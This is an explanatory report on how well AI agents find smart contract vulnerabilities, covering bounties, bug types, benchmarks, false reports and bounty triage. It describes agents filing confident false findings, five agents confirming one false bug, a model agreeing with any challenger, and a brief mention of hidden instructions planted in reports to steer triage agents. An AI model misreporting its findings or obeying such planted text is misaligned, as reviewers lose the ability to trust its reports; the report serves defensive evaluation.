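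Grego AI says the agent first maps how the parts of a codebase depend on each other. Smaller agents then follow different routes through the code on isolated machines. When one of them finds a possible weakness, it builds and runs a proof of concept, and the system discards the bug if the attack doesn't work.

Grego AI says the flaw was discovered entirely by AI, but earning a bounty also involves choosing the project, deciding whether the bug falls within the programme's rules, writing to the developers and answering their questions. The company's chief executive, Justus Hanna, ranks among the world's top 30 bounty hunters and would be good at all of this. The bounty may be strong evidence that an agent can find a valuable bug, but it doesn't show that an agent can run a bounty business alone.

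Balko and Rom's bounty has somewhat better support. Web3 Devs Underground's *The $250K Bug* (2026) advertised a January talk by Balko alongside Mitchell Amador, Immunefi's chief executive. According to the announcement, Balko and Rom's agent made a critical discovery that prevented more than $500 million in losses, found ten high or critical bugs in three months, and made discovery 10,000 times faster. The announcement is promotional, but Amador's participation makes it less likely that the bounty was invented.

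Ten serious bugs in three months would be a better sign of skill than one large payment, because the size of a bounty depends heavily on how much money the flaw put at risk. But nobody outside the team can tell how many contracts the agent examined to find them, or how much Balko and Rom, both security researchers, steered it.

The promoters' claims to a record conflict. The January announcement called $250,000 the highest bounty for an AI-discovered bug. In May, Grego AI called its own $250,000 the largest for a flaw found entirely by AI, which would be false if Anatomist's agent had earned $400,000 a few months earlier. The promoters may define an AI discovery differently, and none of the claims comes with a full account of what the agent did.

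Octane's bounty is smaller but easier to check, because DL News names the software and the organization that paid. The flaw was in the Ethereum client made by Nethermind, which also sells AuditAgent. Nearly 40% of Ethereum's validators used that client. An attacker could have made them miss their turns to add transactions to the blockchain, slowing the network and costing the validators income. The Ethereum Foundation paid $50,000, and Nethermind fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it. Guhu reviewed what the AI flagged, so this find was also the joint work of a person and an AI.

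These bounties are strong evidence that agents can find more than trivial bugs. They are weaker evidence of how agents compare with people because, like the past thefts, they include only successes. Nobody has published a matching list of large bounties that people earned on code that agents had searched without finding anything.

### What is known about attackers

Thieves have the same incentives as bounty hunters, but they leave less evidence of how they work. A blockchain records the transactions that took the money but not how the thief found the flaw. Most claims that AI was involved in a theft are therefore guesses based on the kind of contract the thief chose.

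Thefts from old contracts are especially likely to raise suspicions that AI was used. If many people have looked at a contract for years without noticing a flaw, and someone exploits it just as AI models are improving, AI is an obvious explanation. ohmygod mentions such suspicions about the January 2026 theft from Truebit's five-year-old contract.

Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could repeat the Truebit theft in simulation, but both were released after the actual theft, and no other Anthropic model in the test succeeded. That makes it less likely that an agent available in early January carried out the whole theft alone. A skilled thief could still have used a weaker model for part of the work, tried more than eight times or used another company's model.

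The economic case for attackers using AI is stronger than the direct evidence. The security firm zkSecurity argues that AI can change the risk by making each stage of an attack cheaper, such as learning an unfamiliar codebase, thinking of possible flaws and testing them, even if it can't find and exploit every flaw by itself. An unreliable agent can then be worth using, because one successful theft can pay for many failed attempts.

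Small and old contracts can become worthwhile targets when agents make it cheaper to find flaws. An attack is worth trying when the money at stake exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. If a specialist's time costs $10,000 per contract and the chance of success is 10%, the contract must hold more than $100,000. In the scan of 2,849 contracts, the agent spent about $1,740 for each flaw it found, which lowers the threshold to that amount.

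The lower costs help defenders too, but defenders don't always have someone to pay for the search. The owner of a small or abandoned contract may offer no bounty, and the original developer may be impossible to reach. An honest researcher who scans such contracts loses money even when the agent finds bugs, whereas a thief can use those bugs to take the contract's funds.

If AI were already having a large effect, thefts from small or old contracts should be increasing. The available loss figures don't settle whether they are. The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%* (2026) reports that losses from DeFi exploits fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $680.3 million in 2025. The median loss per exploit fell from $6 million to $1.5 million.

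The median loss may have fallen because thieves moved on to smaller targets, which would fit zkSecurity's argument, but much of the fall came before agents could exploit contracts well. It may also have fallen because larger projects became harder to rob. That explanation may be right, but Immunefi has an interest in it because it sells security services to those projects.

Thefts have since risen, but Immunefi cautions that nobody has established AI's role in the increase. Thieves may be using agents to find flaws. Developers may also be creating more flaws by relying on AI to write code, as in the Moonwell case, and that would increase thefts even if no thief used AI. AI companies may have better evidence, because their records can show customers asking a model to attack a contract. But thieves can avoid those records by running an open-weight model, whose files are public, on their own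 computers.

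## Which bugs agents find and which they miss

Agents find some types of bug far more reliably than others. Even an agent that finds as many bugs as a human auditor is a poor replacement if it misses the ones the auditor would have caught.

### The main types of bug

The simplest type of bug is a missing access check. Anyone can call a public function in a deployed contract, so a function that moves money or changes settings has to check who is calling it. Both new flaws found in the scan of 2,849 contracts were missing restrictions of roughly this kind.

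An unchecked caller is a similar mistake, in which a contract fails to verify that a call comes from a particular program. An exchange contract often calls back into the contract it is trading with to collect payment, and that contract has to confirm that the call comes from the real exchange. SIR Trading's contract did check, but another line overwrote the stored address that the check relied on. According to Zellic, the flaw cost $335,000 in 2025.

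Reentrancy can occur when a contract calls an outside program before updating its own records. The outside program can call the contract again mid-transaction, and the contract then acts on outdated records. In December 2021, thieves used a reentrancy bug to take more than $30 million from a project called Grim.

Arithmetic overflow occurs when a result is too large for the fixed space the EVM gives each number. The result can then wrap around to a small number. Recent versions of Solidity normally cancel the transaction when this happens, but low-level code can bypass the check. An overflow in such code led to a $5 million theft from 1inch, a trading service, in March 2025.

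Price-feed manipulation affects contracts that look up a price before they lend or trade. If the price comes from a small market, an attacker with enough money can briefly distort it and make the contract trade at the false price. The attacker can borrow the money from a DeFi service through a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.

Users approve many actions with cryptographic signatures, and signature replay is the reuse of an old one. If a signature isn't tied to one blockchain, somebody may be able to submit it again on another where the same contract runs.

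In a business logic bug, the code runs as written but contradicts the product's purpose. In one contest, Zellic's agent V12 examined a contract that paid withdrawals in order from a queue and checked that each customer's identity was approved before paying. Both rules are sensible, but together they let one unapproved customer at the front of the queue stop everyone behind from withdrawing.

### How rounding can favour the user

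Rounding errors are harder to spot than most of these. Many DeFi contracts pool their customers' money and give each customer shares in the pool. Suppose a pool holds 150 coins and has issued 100 shares, so each share is worth 1.5 coins. The contract deals only in whole coins and shares. To convert coins into shares, it multiplies by 100 and divides by 150, and Solidity's division drops any fraction.

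If a share is worth 1.5 coins, a customer who deposits 2 coins is due 1.33 shares. The contract rounds down and issues 1 share, so the pool gains half a coin. A customer who withdraws 2 coins should give up 1.33 shares. If the contract uses the same formula, it rounds down again and takes only 1 share, so the customer gains half a coin at the other customers' expense.

| Request | Exact number of shares | If the contract rounds down | If the contract rounds up |
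|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit 2 coins | 1.33 issued | Issues 1, pool gains 0.5 coins | Issues 2, customer gains 1 coin |
| Withdraw 2 coins | 1.33 taken | Takes 1, customer gains 0.5 coins | Takes 2, pool gains 1 coin |

The same line of code is therefore safe in the deposit function and unsafe in the withdrawal function. A reviewer who reads either function alone sees a standard formula and an ordinary division. To notice the bug, the reviewer has to work out which way the money is moving and whom the rounding favours.

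In a real contract, the smallest unit is usually a tiny fraction of a coin, so a single rounding error costs almost nothing. The error becomes dangerous if someone can repeat it many times or make it large relative to the amounts involved.

People miss these flaws too. Xiao and colleagues describe how the $120 million Balancer theft of November 2025 relied on one. Anyone could read the code, and whoever found the flaw first could make a fortune, but the defenders didn't fix it in time.

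Auditors evidently catch many rounding errors. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) sorts 23,818 findings from public audits between 2022 and early 2026, and 562 of them are precision or rounding errors. The errors auditors catch rarely make the news, so one famous theft doesn't show that people are generally bad at finding them.

### What agents found in early 2026

The most detailed results by type of bug come from the EVMbench re-run by Peng and colleagues in February and March 2026. They tested 26 configurations on 40 codebases, and the detection rates ranged from 100% to zero:

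| Codebase | What was wrong | Detection by the 26 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Canto | A well-known type of flaw | All 26 |
| THORWallet and Loop | Well-known types of flaw | 88% on average |
| Abracadabra | Four flaws in pricing, rounding and the setup of a market | 4 found any of them, none found the rounding flaw |
| TraitForge and Wildcat | Subtle or project-specific flaws | 4% on average |
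| Coinbase wallet | Replay on another blockchain | 1 |
| Sequence wallet | Two flaws in how it checks signatures | None |

Peng and colleagues give missing access checks and straightforward reentrancy as examples of the well-known types.

These rates describe the typical configuration more than the best one. Twelve of the 26 configurations used GPT-5.3-Codex and four used GPT-5.2, so the averages mostly reflect two OpenAI models. Only one configuration used Claude Opus 4.6, but it was the one that found the Coinbase flaw, so a developer who used the best model available would have learned of that bug.

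The Coinbase wallet lets its owners approve some changes once and apply them on several blockchains. One such change removes an owner by their position in a list. If the list reads Ann, Ben, Cal on one blockchain and Ann, Cal, Ben on another, an approval to remove owner number 2 would remove Ben on the first and Cal on the second. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended identifying the owner directly instead of by position, which is how the developers fixed the bug.

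Abracadabra, a lending project, had four high-severity flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found a price-feed manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6 alone found a flaw in how the project set up a new market, by following a series of calls through three contracts. Every configuration missed a rounding flaw, where the code used a function that rounds down instead of one that rounds up.

One of the two bugs in Sequence let someone bypass a safeguard, called the checkpointer, by chaining signatures together. Claude Opus 4.6 looked at the checkpointer and chained signatures and reported that they were secure. This is more worrying than an ordinary miss because a developer who trusted the report might have stopped checking the code that contained the bug.

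None of these case studies involves the four answer-key entries that OpenZeppelin disputed.

Results on real thefts were similarly uneven. Peng and colleagues tested eight configurations on 22 incidents that occurred after mid-February 2026. All or nearly all detected the flaw in six incidents, only one detected it in five, and none did in four. The four missed flaws included one that let someone use a flash loan to create too many tokens and another that involved a race to set up a new contract.

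### Whether the bug is visible in one function

Peng and colleagues observe that the six easy incidents each involved a clear mistake within a single function. The hard ones typically involved several contracts, or assumptions about how another project's code would behave. This plausibly explains the difference in difficulty, because an agent can judge a short function on reading it, but to find a flaw spread over several contracts, it has to suspect a connection between them and then trace it.

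There are exceptions in both directions. In one incident, the bug was confined to a single function, which failed to check that the caller was the real exchange, but only Claude Opus 4.6 found it. GLM-5 reported only unrelated problems in the same code. Conversely, the Abracadabra flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 found by itself spanned three contracts.

A bug can be in one function without being visible there. *CyberChainBench* asks agents to name the function where the smallest edit would fix the bug. In the rounding example, that is the withdrawal function, but nothing in it looks wrong until the reader considers who gains from the rounding.

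Peng and colleagues also described the bugs after seeing which ones agents had missed, which makes it easy to find a pattern. A stronger test would have experts label whether each bug is visible in one function before any agent looked at the code.

### Whether the bug resembles published ones

Language models learn from published text, so they might mainly find the kinds of bug that people have already described. That would still include many bugs. Sigma Prime found in an internal sample of its past reviews that, on average, 80% of findings were repeats of known types.

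How often a bug type appears in audits doesn't explain much about which bugs agents find, however. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* counts 491 reentrancy findings, or 2.1% of the total, slightly fewer than its 562 rounding errors. Yet Peng and colleagues list straightforward reentrancy among the easy bugs and subtle rounding errors among the hard ones. Reentrancy has been notorious since the mid-2010s, so training data may include more about it from sources other than audits, but rounding errors aren't obscure either, and OpenZeppelin (2026) lists them among the usual bugs of 2025.

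Nearly all the models missed bugs that had already been published. The Coinbase and Abracadabra contests took place in March 2024, more than a year before the training cutoffs that OpenZeppelin gives for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the contest reports may have been in the models' training data.

The Sequence contest, by contrast, took place in October 2025, after both cutoffs. The agents' complete failure there fits the idea that they struggle with unfamiliar bugs, but Sequence is only one codebase, and its bugs also seem to have been unusually intricate.

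*Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why a model with knowledge of rounding might still miss a rounding flaw. A model that writes its own checklist may include a general rule, such as multiplying before dividing, but leave out the direction in which a pool should round. And a model that receives a correct checklist may not follow it faithfully. The paper illustrates both failures with a single contract, so it doesn't establish how common they are.

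*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* examined 83 packages of audit instructions and found that they covered many types of bugs but focused much more on some than others. An agent that relies on such packages may improve most at finding the types of bugs that the packages' developers thought of.

*Beyond Copying* (October 2026), a benchmark, tests whether agents do more than copy old attacks. It places real flaws in altered versions of the original projects, so that the original attack no longer works. One case is based on a theft from Audius, a music service, in which an upgrade had left part of a contract open to being set up again. The altered version adds two steps that an attacker must complete first. The model Qwen3.8-Max identified the flaw, worked out the extra steps and completed the simulated theft.

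In another case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash explained the flaw correctly but failed to prepare the attack properly. The explanation alone would have been enough for an audit. These cases were chosen to show contrasting outcomes, so they don't show how often agents succeed. But the Audius case is good evidence that a model can adapt its knowledge of an old bug to code that works differently.

### Whether finding it requires knowing what the code was meant to do

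A missing step is a bug only if the contract was supposed to include it. Human auditors can read the project's documents and ask the developers what they intended, while an agent with only the code has to infer it.

Names in code often show what the code is meant to do. In one contest, V12 examined an exchange where users could place orders that would execute only when the price was below a chosen level. The code had a flag named "isBelowPrice" but compared the prices the wrong way round. If the flag had been called "x", the comparison would have looked reasonable. V12 and 15 other researchers reported the bug.

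*Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) points out that the names in existing sets of vulnerable contracts often hint at the bug. An agent that relies on those hints would do worse on code with vague or misleading names, so tests on these contracts may make agents look better than they are.

The best evidence on bugs that depend on a program's intended behaviour comes from ordinary software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. The researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 past logic bugs in software such as the database SQLite. The model received only the source code in blind trials, and was also given the rule that the code broke in informed trials.

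Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results for the four methods that the researchers tried:

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The agent tries to prove informally that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| The model helps a program that tries many inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
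| The model guides a tool that analyses possible paths through the code | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed |

With the two methods that relied on reading and reasoning, the model found nearly every bug once it was given the rule to check. Most of its misses in the blind trials therefore came from not having the rule, rather than from an inability to follow the code.

The informed trials probably exaggerate the value of knowing what the code is meant to do, because the researchers gave the agent the one rule that the code broke, which was also a hint. A real project might have hundreds of rules and break only two, so an agent given all of them would have a harder job. Each result also combines three runs per bug.

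Smart contracts differ from databases and image software, but the findings probably apply to them to some extent. Anthropic says logic bugs caused almost all the vulnerabilities in its smart contract study.

Intention also helps explain why agents do well on missing access checks. An agent has to know who should be allowed to use a function, but the answer is much the same in most contracts. For example, strangers shouldn't be able to withdraw the owner's money. Far fewer contracts need the rule that the Coinbase wallet broke, which is that one approval must remove the same person on every blockchain.

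The explanation fits rounding bugs less well. The rule that a pool shouldn't lose money when it rounds applies to nearly all pools, so an agent shouldn't need the project's documents to know it. The hard part seems to be applying the rule everywhere the code divides.

Finding business logic bugs should depend most on knowing what the code is meant to do, and several firms say agents are weak at it. Nethermind said AuditAgent needed to improve on these bugs in 2025. Mansouri says the medium-severity bugs agents still missed in Dedaub's second run tended to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested four language models and found that their summaries of contracts were plausible but lacked the detailed understanding an audit requires.

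Nethermind and Dedaub both sell human audits, and neither published a count of missed bugs by type. Some of the misses Dedaub reported may be due to the Move language rather than the type of bug. Still, both firms' accounts agree with the pattern in the test by Anthropic, which had no audits to sell.

### Simple bugs that people miss

If agents are best at simple mistakes, their value depends on how many bugs are simple. Based on more than 1,000 of its audits, Zellic estimates that roughly 70% of all bugs are coding mistakes rather than flaws in design or business logic. It says the share is similar for critical and high-severity bugs.

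The figures in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* are compatible with this. Logic errors make up 14.6% of findings, price manipulation 4.3% and problems with links between blockchains 3.7%. Counting all of these as design flaws gives a total of 22.6%, which leaves about 77% for everything else. The comparison is loose, because some logic errors are simple slips and "everything else" includes minor complaints about code quality.

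Agents also miss some coding mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.5% on EVMbench. If 70% of the bugs in EVMbench were coding mistakes and the model found no other kind, it would have found about two-thirds of them. It also found some deeper flaws, so the true share would be lower.

Bug counts also understate the danger of less common types. Price manipulation accounts for only 4.3% of audit findings but a much larger share of the money stolen.

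But people overlook simple bugs too. Zellic lists four thefts in which the project's auditors had missed the flaw and V12 later found it without help. Three are the thefts from 1inch, SIR Trading and Grim. The fourth was a $31 million theft from MonoX, a trading project that let users swap a token for itself, which distorted the token's price.

These cases show that some audits miss mistakes an agent can recognize, but they don't show how often this happens. Zellic chose them from V12's successes and doesn't say how many thefts involved bugs that V12 missed. The Grim and MonoX thefts happened in 2021, so the models behind V12 may also have been trained on descriptions of them.

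People sometimes miss a simple bug because nobody asked them to look for it. zkSecurity describes two exploits from 2026 involving zero-knowledge proofs, which let a contract confirm a claim without seeing the data behind it. In both, the developers hadn't properly finished a one-time setup procedure. Audits usually don't cover that procedure, but zkSecurity says an AI given a very simple prompt detects the problem immediately. In one case, friendly hackers used the flaw to rescue about $1.5 million before thieves could take it.

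An agent is useful for such bugs even if it is no more skilled than an auditor, because running it on one more component costs very little, while an audit firm would charge for the extra days.

### Which limits have moved since March 2026

Agents have improved at inferring what code was meant to do. Anthropic's researchers ran the blind code-review test on nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 logic bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Peng and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The gain is large, but memorization could account for part of it because some of the bugs had been public since 2016.

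Agents now seem able to recognize at least some price-feed manipulation bugs. In a16z's April 2026 test, GPT-5.4 recognized them every time, though the researchers had told it what to look for. In one of the altered projects in *Beyond Copying*, Qwen3.8-Max distorted a price and profited from it.

There is less evidence about rounding bugs. Dria's agent Kai found a rounding error in Wildcat soon after EVMbench's launch, although the configurations that Peng and colleagues tested averaged only 4% on that codebase. So at least one purpose-built agent found a rounding bug that most general agents missed. But in July, *Knowledge Over Parameters* still described rounding as a problem for language models.

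Other gains are hard to link to a particular type of bug. On EVMbench, AuditAgent found about 23 more bugs than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the March re-run, so it must have found at least that many bugs that Claude missed. Nethermind doesn't say which types of bugs these were, only that complex logic remains difficult for automated tools.

No one seems to have published results on whether late-2026 models can find the Sequence bugs or Abracadabra's rounding flaw. Such results would be hard to trust because the contest reports and the paper by Peng and colleagues now publicly explain those bugs. Researchers would need to test the models on new bugs of the same types, in code the models haven't seen.

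## False reports and the work of checking them

An agent can find every bug and still be of little use if most of its reports are wrong and somebody has to read them all. Suppose exactly two of the 2,849 contracts in Anthropic's scan were vulnerable, and an agent flagged both but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. About 28 of its 30 reports would be false.

The agent does badly because vulnerable contracts are rare in this set. Its false positive rate, the share of sound contracts that it wrongly flags, is only 1%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 7%. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* reports the two measures separately, and they can differ enormously. Here is the same agent on three sets of 2,849 contracts:

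| Vulnerable contracts | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 7% |
| 142 (5%) | 142 | 27 | 84% |
| 1,425 (50%) | 1,425 | 14 | 99% |

This agent would therefore look excellent in a test where half the contracts are vulnerable, but would disappoint a developer who then ran it on live contracts. The arithmetic is similar within a single codebase. If 5 of 500 functions contain a bug, and an agent flags all 5 along with 4% of the rest, it produces about 20 false reports and 5 real ones.

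Many benchmarks can't detect false reports. Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026), in *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, point out that earlier tests used either artificial contracts or only vulnerable ones, which limits how well they can measure false alarms. EVMbench scores only recall. Nethermind recommends the benchmark SCABench, which includes all the findings from each contest so that testers can measure precision too. When an agent reports something outside those findings, someone still has to check whether it is a real bug that the contestants missed. Hu and colleagues did this by hand for a bug report from their agent Heimdallr that wasn't in the contest's findings.

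A senior engineer at the software company Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes checking a typical bounty report, according to the company's *Agents vs. agents*. At that rate, checking the 30 alarms in the example would take 15 to 30 hours. The $218 simulated profit from Anthropic's scan would pay for that work at no more than about $15 an hour.

### How many reports are right

Early models had very low precision. *The Deception Delta* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 and Claude examined 52 contracts that attackers had stolen from. The models found roughly 40% of the vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% of their reports were correct. Someone checking the reports would have had to reject more than 19 for each correct one.

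In March 2026, Cecuro tested agents running plain Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, on three live contests, and all 93 of their findings were false. If those findings were independent, the agents' true precision could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The limit is probably somewhat higher, because five agents reading the same code are likely to make the same mistakes.

Cecuro's *Five AI Agents Unanimously Confirmed a Security Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the agents nearly always gave correct line numbers and traced the code properly, but drew the wrong conclusions from it. Their top-ranked finding wrongly stated that an out-of-date debt figure would make a lending project's record of total borrowing grow too large, when the record was only catching up with the correct value. The finding survived four rounds of automated review, and all five agents confirmed it. When a researcher pointed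 out the mistake, the model immediately agreed.

Five agents built on the same model can share the same misunderstanding, so they don't review a report independently. If each had a separate 20% chance of approving a false report, all five would approve it about once in 3,000 times. But if they share the misunderstanding that led the first agent to approve it, the other four approvals add almost no evidence that the report is correct.

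Cecuro also reports that the model could explain why its findings were wrong when asked, and concludes that the model had the necessary knowledge all along. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models tend to agree with the person questioning them. The model might have retracted a real bug just as readily, and Cecuro had no valid findings to test this on.

Cecuro, which sells a competing agent, does not name an outside judge for the 93 findings, though it published its data online. The result conflicts less with the same model's 47.5% score on EVMbench than Cecuro suggests, because an agent can find nearly half the known bugs and still file hundreds of false reports.

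Sherlock's *Web3 Audit Benchmark* compares the company's own tool, Sherlock AI, with two general models. In February 2026, Sherlock ran all three on code from a September 2024 contest for Flayer, a trading project for digital collectibles. A senior researcher who hadn't helped develop the tool judged every report.

| Tool | Reports | Valid, by Sherlock's count | Distinct serious bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
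| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 1 (6%) | 1 (6%) |
| Sherlock AI | 38 | 21 (55%) | 21 (55%) |

The last column is a fairer comparison because Sherlock counted a duplicate and a minor remark among GPT-5.2's valid reports but left a similar remark out of Claude's.

Sherlock AI's clearest advantage is the number of bugs it found: 21, compared with 2 for GPT-5.2 and 1 for Claude. It isn't clear that its reports were more reliable than GPT-5.2's. Sherlock AI was right in 55% of its reports and GPT-5.2 in 25%, but GPT-5.2 filed only eight. If the two tools were equally precise, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The gap in precision between Sherlock AI and Claude is too large to be chance. Sherlock AI also gave the reviewer 17 false reports to reject, more than Claude's 14.

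Sherlock's prompt may have added to the general models' false reports by telling them to return between 8 and 20 findings. A model that had found only two bugs would have had to come up with six more. GPT-5.2 returned exactly eight, the minimum. The reviewer also marked Claude's reports as invalid when they gave no concrete attack, and some of those reports may have described real bugs badly. Sherlock warns that the general models may have seen the contest's results in training, but the same could be true of the models its own tool uses.

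Other companies' contest results imply higher precision, though the companies chose which results to announce. The implied precision is 64% for GatlingX's Hackbot (7 of 11 reports) and 94% for Octane's AI with Guhu reviewing its output (16 of 17).

These figures all come from older models. No outside tester seems to have published a precision figure for smart contract reports by Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Dedaub tested both models but checked only part of their output by hand.

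### Requiring a working test

Requiring a working test is one way to remove false reports. Grego AI's system discards any suspected bug that its agents can't demonstrate.

XBOW, whose agent looks for bugs in ordinary software, relies on this kind of check. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, the agent topped the bounty platform's US leaderboard with 285 reported vulnerabilities. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits fixed, rule-based tests and advises people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

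In the example of 30 alarms, suppose that a tenth of the 28 false ones pass the test and the agent can demonstrate both real bugs. About five reports remain, two of them real, so precision rises from 7% to about 40%. But if the agent can demonstrate only one of the two bugs, the test halves the agent's recall.

The loss of recall depends on what the test requires. In Peng and colleagues' experiment on recent thefts, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 13 of 20 flaws but couldn't profit from any. A test that accepts only profitable attacks would have discarded all 13 correct reports. Showing that a contract breaks one of its own rules is easier than profiting from the flaw. For a rounding bug, for example, a test could withdraw two coins and check whether the remaining customers' shares lost value.

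Running the code would have immediately disproved some of the false claims in Cecuro's test. One agent, for example, wrote that part of a transaction's changes can survive after the transaction is cancelled, which is impossible on Ethereum.

In another false report, an agent complained that anyone could call a certain function. A test would have confirmed this, but the project's documents stated that the function was meant to be public. To catch this kind of false report, someone has to know what the code should do, which a test of its behavior doesn't show.

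Other real bugs are hard to demonstrate in a simple simulation:

- **Bugs that depend on timing.** OpenAI says the grader for EVMbench's exploit mode replays transactions one after another, so it can't handle attacks that need precise timing.
- **Bugs that involve several blockchains.** EVMbench simulates only one at a time, but the Coinbase wallet bug needs two.
- **Bugs from which nobody profits.** A test that looks for stolen money would find nothing wrong with the blocked withdrawal queue that V12 reported.

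Testers can work around each of these, for example by simulating two blockchains or checking whether customers can still withdraw. But the agent then has to design the right test, and it may make the same mistake in the test as in its report.

This has apparently happened with bugs on EVMbench's answer key. OpenZeppelin says the demonstrations for two of the four entries it disputes are misleading. One relies on the arithmetic of an older version of Solidity. The other checks a balance during a transaction, before the contract has finished updating it. A sound test has to use the contract's actual compiler version and check the final result.

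### The flood of reports in 2026

Bounty platforms began to receive far more reports once AI made them easy to write. Most of the figures come from ordinary software rather than smart contracts. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bounty programme in January 2026. HackerOne suspended new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty in April, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. The AI-generated reports, which included real discoveries as well as poor submissions, overwhelmed the people who had to check them and fix the bugs.

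Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne received 130% more submissions in the third quarter than a year earlier. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Checking them all at 30 to 60 minutes each would take about 700 to 1,400 hours.

Around the start of October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through its bounty programme. Google attributed this to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Google stopped paying for tails*).

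Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer who sees the reports sent to the project's security list, describes a different trend (quoted in Willison, 2026). The list received two or three reports a week about two years ago. That later rose to roughly ten a week, and the increase was worthless AI output. By April 2026 the list was receiving five to ten a day, and so many of them were correct, most of the total, that the project needed more maintainers.

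Tarreau's account suggests that better models, or more careful users, can make AI-assisted reports mostly correct. Google's experience six months later suggests that this hadn't happened everywhere. The difference may be in who submits the reports, since an open bounty attracts people who run a tool and send whatever it produces.

Correct reports can be a burden too. Every day, Tarreau now sees duplicate reports from different people who found the same bug, which never used to happen. Lee says this happens because several researchers run AI tools on the same public code. Smart contracts are probably at least as prone to duplicate reports, because their code is often public and their bounties are large.

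HackenProof's *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services* says most raw bounty submissions are duplicates, outside the programme's rules or false, and that AI adds to the volume. HackenProof sells triage, so it benefits if customers worry about this. One bounty programme on HackenProof rejects AI-generated reports unless they include a working demonstration.

Immunefi publishes the number of valid reports. There were 837 in the first half of 2026, for which researchers earned about $13.45 million, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*. Calculating precision would also require the number of reports that Immunefi rejected.

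### Human reports are often wrong too

Bounty reports were unreliable before the flood of AI-generated submissions. Elastic says its analysts already spent most of their time on reports that it closed without treating them as vulnerabilities. Synack's *Nobody’s in the Cockpit* reports that 95% of the submissions to curl were invalid, but only about a fifth of all submissions were obvious AI noise. Roughly three-quarters were therefore invalid for other reasons, though AI may have contributed less obviously to some of them. Synack sells security testing that involves people, so it has no reason to exaggerate human mistakes.

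According to HackerOne's *Hai Triage*, 60% to 80% of submissions are invalid, so 20% to 40% are valid. The valid shares for Sherlock AI (55%) and Hackbot (64%) are higher, so the best purpose-built agents may already be more precise than the average bounty submitter, but this is a low standard because anyone can submit a report.

A fairer comparison would use professional audit teams, but their error rate is hard to measure. Auditors discuss their findings with each other and with the developers before publishing, so outsiders never see many of the mistakes. An agent's raw output should be compared with an auditor's first list of suspicions, which audit firms don't usually publish.

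### Valid reports that triage rejects

Platforms now also use AI to check the reports. HackerOne's agents process close to half of all submissions, closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, but gives no error rate. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent closed, a person reviews it. HackenProof offers fully automated first-pass triage but recommends having analysts confirm every decision.

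Faster triage matters to good researchers. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (May 2026) quoted Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, as saying that organizations were taking far longer to review real flaws. By October, according to Lee, HackerOne was validating 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

Elastic has published more detail than the platforms. Its agent analyses a report, then a second AI reviewer assesses the report before seeing the first analysis. The results matched past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports and typically cost about $2 per report. But if people had rejected 60% to 80% of these reports, in line with HackerOne's range, a system that rejected every report would have matched 60% to 80% of their decisions.

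The more important figure is the share of valid reports that the agent would reject, which Elastic doesn't give. On a smaller sample of 300 reports, the agent reached 84% accuracy and 68% precision. If 90 of the 300 reports were valid, these figures imply that it rejected about 11 of them, or 12%. If 75 were valid, it rejected 24, or 32%. Both calculations depend on the human decisions being correct, and some may not have been.

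Elastic found that early versions of its agent adopted a report's wording without checking it in over 30% of analyses. The agent could therefore accept a false bug because it was described confidently, or reject a real one because it was described poorly. A dishonest submitter can also hide instructions to the agent in a report. Elastic doesn't let its agent close reports or reply to researchers, and a person makes every final decision.

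Nethermind tested wrongful rejection on smart contracts by having an agent, AuditAgent, filter its own findings. Its EVMbench scores before and after filtering imply that the filter rejected about 8 of the 89 known bugs AuditAgent had found, or 9%. Filtering also cut the number of findings per known bug from about 36 to 10. That is a good trade if a person would otherwise give up on the longer list, but a poor one if any of the eight rejected bugs could be used to drain the contract.

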